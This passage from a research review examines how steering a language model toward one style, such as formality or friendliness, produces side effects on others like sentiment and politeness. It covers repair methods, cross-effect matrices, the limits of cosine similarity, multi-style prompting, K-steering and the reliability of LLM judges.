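"Expert" also made the same model less efficient, but by adding caveats, alternatives and words such as "robust" and "complex". The judge rated its answers less efficient in 52% of pairs when the task was to process a given text, and in 62% to 80% on more open topics. Side effects show more when the task leaves the model more choice in what to write. Similarly, Konen and colleagues' sentiment steering barely changed factual answers.

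### What it costs to repair a side effect

Cho and colleagues next tried to undo one side effect for each model and type of conversation. They chose the pair of styles whose effect most contradicted the similarity of the two words, which was often "friendly" lowering "professional". They compared four methods:

- Prompting names both styles, as in "Please be friendly but professional".
- Steering keeps the original instruction and adds a difference-of-means vector for the affected style.
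- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the answers that the combined prompt produced.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer those answers to the ones with the side effect.

The table shows average changes in win rate, in percentage points. A requested style counts as lost if its win rate fell from above 50% to below 50%.

| Method | Requested style | Affected style, in the desired direction | Requested style lost |
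|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | −13.5 | +28.5 | 12.5% of settings |
| Steering | −21.9 | +19.2 | 41.7% |
| DPO | −26.9 | +29.8 | 58.3% |
| SFT | −22.1 | +26.6 | 16.7% |

Every method weakened the style the developer had asked for. Prompting did best, though its averages include two models that the other methods couldn't use because their weights are not public. In the detailed results for the 12 settings common to all four methods, prompting still had the smallest loss, about 17 points, and also the largest gain, about 32 points.

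Steering may work better if the vectors are computed or applied differently. Cho and colleagues computed each vector from the last token of a bare template that named a topic and a style, and added it at a single strength. Wang and colleagues' experiments with Causal-Steer suggest that last-token vectors can fail where averages over many tokens work.

One published example shows that restoring professionalism can also change the opinion a model gives. A student says that the teacher should give the class more time for an assignment. Qwen3.5-9B agrees that the deadline is "too tight" in both its plain and friendly answers. After DPO training to restore professionalism, the model begins "While the current deadline is firm" and suggests raising any "extenuating circumstances" with the instructor. It sounds more professional but no longer takes the student's side. The steered model still says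 "I completely agree with you." This is only one example, but a developer who checked only professionalism and friendliness would miss the change.

### A matrix of side effects

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects on a larger scale, with 67 behaviours in three small open models. The behaviours range from explaining code to refusing dangerous requests. They don't include formality, politeness or sentiment, and the closest are empathy, humour, keeping a consistent tone and adapting to an audience.

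They computed a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour and kept the 47 to 52 per model that reliably changed their own target. They steered with each vector at five strengths while the model answered 96 prompts, with four samples at each strength. Another language model then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, usually from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the side effect is the slope of the line that best relates the score s to the steering strength α:

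slope = Σ (α − mean α) · s / Σ (α − mean α)²

Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average empathy scores are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.7. The top of the fraction is −4.0 − 2.1 + 0 + 2.4 + 5.4 = 1.7 and the bottom is 10, so the slope is 0.17. Across the full range of strengths, this slope gives a rise in empathy of 4 × 0.17 = 0.68 points. Averaging the slopes over all prompts gives one cell of a cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each scored one.

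Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the off-target effects were statistically significant. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, and on the two larger models the strongest tenth of these effects exceeded 0.75 points. Steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points in a small control experiment, so the effects don't come from merely disturbing the activations.

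A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. It ranges from brief answers to answers in which the model volunteers suggestions, examples and background. Many vectors had similar side effects because they changed how much the model elaborated. But roughly half of the significant effects stayed much the same after Ong and colleagues removed this pattern.

A formality vector could easily have this side effect too. In 3LF, the three-level dataset from Yu and colleagues, formal sentences average 80 characters and informal ones 49. A model steered towards that kind of formality would probably write more, and a longer review has more room for reservations. The review's sentiment might then become milder only because the model had added a paragraph on drawbacks. Cho and colleagues' length control would help to distinguish this from a change in how the verdict is worded.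 Ong and colleagues let length vary, but estimate that it explains at most 19% of the variance in the effects.

### Why the cosine is a poor predictor

The similarity between two steering vectors is a weak predictor of side effects, so comparing the formality and sentiment vectors probably can't replace steering with them. In Ong and colleagues' tests on held-out behaviours, the plain cosine between two vectors explained 6% of the variance in side effects in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen2.5-7B. The best of several adjusted versions explained 23%. Bhandari and colleagues likewise found that perpendicular trait vectors still interfere.

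The cosine similarity between two style directions is the same in either order, so it can't show how side effects differ depending on which style is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among the pairs where both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this.

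When steering style a changes style b differently than steering b changes a, no symmetric measure can predict both effects. The cosine between a and b is the same in either order, so it gives the same prediction for both. If the true effects are +0.5 and −0.5, any nonzero prediction has the wrong sign for one of them, and a prediction of zero misses both.

Opposite signs can arise because a model may read a property along a different direction from the one that best produces it. Let the steering vectors for two styles A and B be

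v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1)

and suppose that later layers read the two styles along

r_A = (1, −0.5) and r_B = (0.5, 1)

Each vector raises its own style by 1. Steering with v_A also raises B by 0.5 (v_A · r_B = 0.5), and steering with v_B lowers A by 0.5 (v_B · r_A = −0.5). Neither effect shows up in the cosine between v_A and v_B, which is zero.

Ong and colleagues built their forecasting method on this distinction. They fitted a probe r for each scored behaviour and a matrix W that estimates how an activation changes between the steered layer and a later one, using only text from the unsteered model. The predicted effect of steering i on behaviour j is

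(W v_i) · r_j

which generally differs from (W v_j) · r_i. Its correlation with the measured ranking of side effects was between 0.27 and 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain cosine. Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time.

But the cosine did almost as well on this last test. In its own top tenth of predictions, it got the sign right 66% to 75% of the time, and the difference between the methods was not statistically significant in any of the models. A large cosine between formality and sentiment is therefore a useful warning that steering one may change the other, though a small cosine is only weak evidence that it won't.

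The forecasting method would be easy to try on formality and sentiment, since it needs only a formality vector, a sentiment probe and ordinary text. Its predictions are too rough to replace a steering experiment, but they could show which layers or vectors are worth testing with one.

### Setting two styles at once

A side effect matters less if a developer can correct it by also specifying the affected property. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, tested this with prompts that set two properties, each on a scale from 0 to 4. They paired formality with assertiveness, politeness with clarity, and humour with persuasiveness. For each pair, they asked three models for texts at all five levels of one property. GPT-4.1 then ranked the texts, and the researchers computed the correlation between the requested and judged order.

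The table gives the average correlations for written arguments, first when the prompt set only one property and then when it also set the second to a random level:

| Model | Formality alone | With random assertiveness | Politeness alone | With random clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

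Labroo and colleagues emphasise the losses, and Llama's loss of control over formality is severe. But Gemma and Qwen kept nearly all of theirs, so assertiveness and formality don't inherently conflict. Some models can even combine humour and persuasiveness, the pair in the paper's title. Qwen's correlation for humour in arguments fell only from 0.92 to 0.88 when persuasiveness varied.

Part of the loss may occur because a prompt with two numerical scales is harder to follow than a prompt with one, regardless of how the two properties relate. Adding an irrelevant second instruction to a one-scale prompt, such as a request for British spelling, would show how much of the loss comes from having to follow two instructions. The low scores for clarity are also hard to interpret. Llama's correlation for clarity in arguments was −0.02 even when clarity was the only property in the prompt, so there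 was no control for a second property to reduce.

Assertiveness is a useful stand-in for the strength of an opinion, because a formal reviewer can still be blunt. But it doesn't indicate whether the opinion is positive or negative. Using sentiment as the second property in the same set-up would show whether a model can write very formal praise as readily as very formal criticism.

K-steering attempts something similar inside the model. Narmeen developed it at the company Martian, and a colleague, Luke, presented early results in the blog post *Steering Language Models in Multiple Directions Simultaneously*. The usual way to steer towards two tones is to average their vectors, which halves the push towards each. K-steering instead trains a small neural network to recognise six tones from an activation: helpful, expert, casual, cautious, empathetic and concise. It then defines a loss

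L(h) = −(average score for the wanted tones) + (average score for the unwanted tones)

and moves the activation in the direction that lowers this loss fastest:

h′ = h − α∇L(h)

The gradient ∇L depends on the activation, so the push can differ from token to token, whereas an ordinary steering vector stays the same.

A second classifier scored Llama 3.2 3B's output for a casual and a cautious tone. The average probability of the two tones was 0.12 without steering, 0.33 with averaged vectors and 0.99 with K-steering. With three tones, K-steering's scores were mostly between 0.35 and 0.85, and one tone sometimes almost vanished.

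These scores come from the steered activations at the same layer, not from the output text. K-steering searches for changes that raise one classifier's scores, and a second classifier trained on similar data may respond to the same changes even if a reader would notice little difference. Luke acknowledges that scoring activations may be less reliable than scoring the outputs.

The published example of a casual answer is also more positive than the original. When asked about the structure of the human heart, the unsteered model calls it "a muscular organ". The model steered towards casual and concise, and away from expert, calls it "a pretty amazing organ" and its structure "pretty cool too". The training data could explain this, because the prompt for casual answers asked for "an upbeat vibe" and suggested exclamation points. The example therefore can't show whether casual language by itself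 makes a model more favourable.

### Register changes that come with a task

A model's register also changes with the writing task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between two countries, for example which has "better vibes", while writing something formal (a news article or school essay) or informal (a Reddit post or video blog script). They also asked the models to choose without a writing task.

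These choices are close to sentiment because they involve a favourable judgement. In Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly changed the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 3 of 30. All five models favoured richer countries more than usual when they had no writing task, and poorer countries more than usual in the video blog scripts.

Register may have contributed, but each task also changes the audience and sometimes the point of view. A video blogger speaks in the first person to followers, and a journalist writes for the general public. A fairer test of register would keep the task the same and ask for, say, a formal Reddit post and a casual one.

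Trhlik and colleagues also had nine models write freely on 100 topics in the same five conditions and scored the texts with an emotion classifier. They split the variation in average scores among the models, the writing tasks and combinations of the two. The task accounted for 71% of the variation in joy and 67% in sadness, far more than the model did, but only 14% in anger. The differences were small, typically about 0.3 percentage points from a reference text.

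They also found that the models, when given no writing task, reasoned in a formal, essay-like register and hedged more than in any other condition. If unsteered text is already fairly formal, steering has more room to make it casual than to make it more formal. This may be partly why most of the effect Kialy and colleagues found was on the informal side. A side effect on sentiment could be similarly lopsided, so researchers should report the two directions separately.

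### Judges and counted markers

Most of these results depend on how a language model judge interprets "professional" or "polite". Cho and colleagues asked the judge which of two answers was more polite, without defining politeness or allowing a tie. Asking for friendly, engaging or empathetic answers tended to raise their politeness scores too. Those answers may really have been more polite, or the judge may rate any warm answer as polite.

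Agreement between judges can't settle this. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B chose the same answer in 76% of about 844,000 comparisons, and their average win rates for each pair of styles correlated at 0.98. Averaging cancels most random errors but doesn't remove a shared bias, so the averages would still agree if both judges mistook warmth for politeness.

Rewording the judge's instructions has the same limitation. When Kialy and colleagues gave their formality judge three versions of its prompt, the scores for 120 texts had correlations between 0.77 and 0.94. These scores agreed less well with human ratings than with each other. In Ong and colleagues' study, one author rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. The ratings reached the planned level of agreement with the judge on only four behaviours, including empathy, which had a correlation of 0.99.

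Researchers could test a judge with requests in which warmth and politeness differ. "Would you mind moving your car?" is polite and distant, while "Shift your car, you absolute legend" is warm and leaves little room to refuse. If the judge rates the second as more polite, it is measuring warmth. Researchers could also test whether sentiment affects formality scores by having the judge score equally formal praise and criticism of the same product. If it consistently rates the criticism as more formal, some of the apparent link between formality and sentiment comes from the scoring.

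The alternative is to count features of the text, such as passives, contractions, words of Latin origin and nouns made from verbs ("investigation" for "investigate"). A count is easy to check, and the text's warmth doesn't bias it. Counting also avoids the overlap between formality and technical difficulty in the judge's instructions for Causal-Steer. With separate counts, a researcher can see which kind of feature changed.

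However, counts miss most of the tone. "Your contribution was appreciated" is kind, unlike "Your contribution was tolerated", but both have the same number of words, the same passive construction and the same noun made from a verb. Bad writing can also score well, since a model that fills every sentence with passives will score as very formal even if no careful writer would write that way.

Counted markers don't measure tone, which is partly an advantage when testing formality against sentiment, because the formality score should not depend on whether a text is positive or negative. The counts can measure formality while a separate, graded score measures sentiment, and human raters can check a sample for both. If the judge's formality rating changes but the counts barely do, the model's tone may only have become cooler or warmer.
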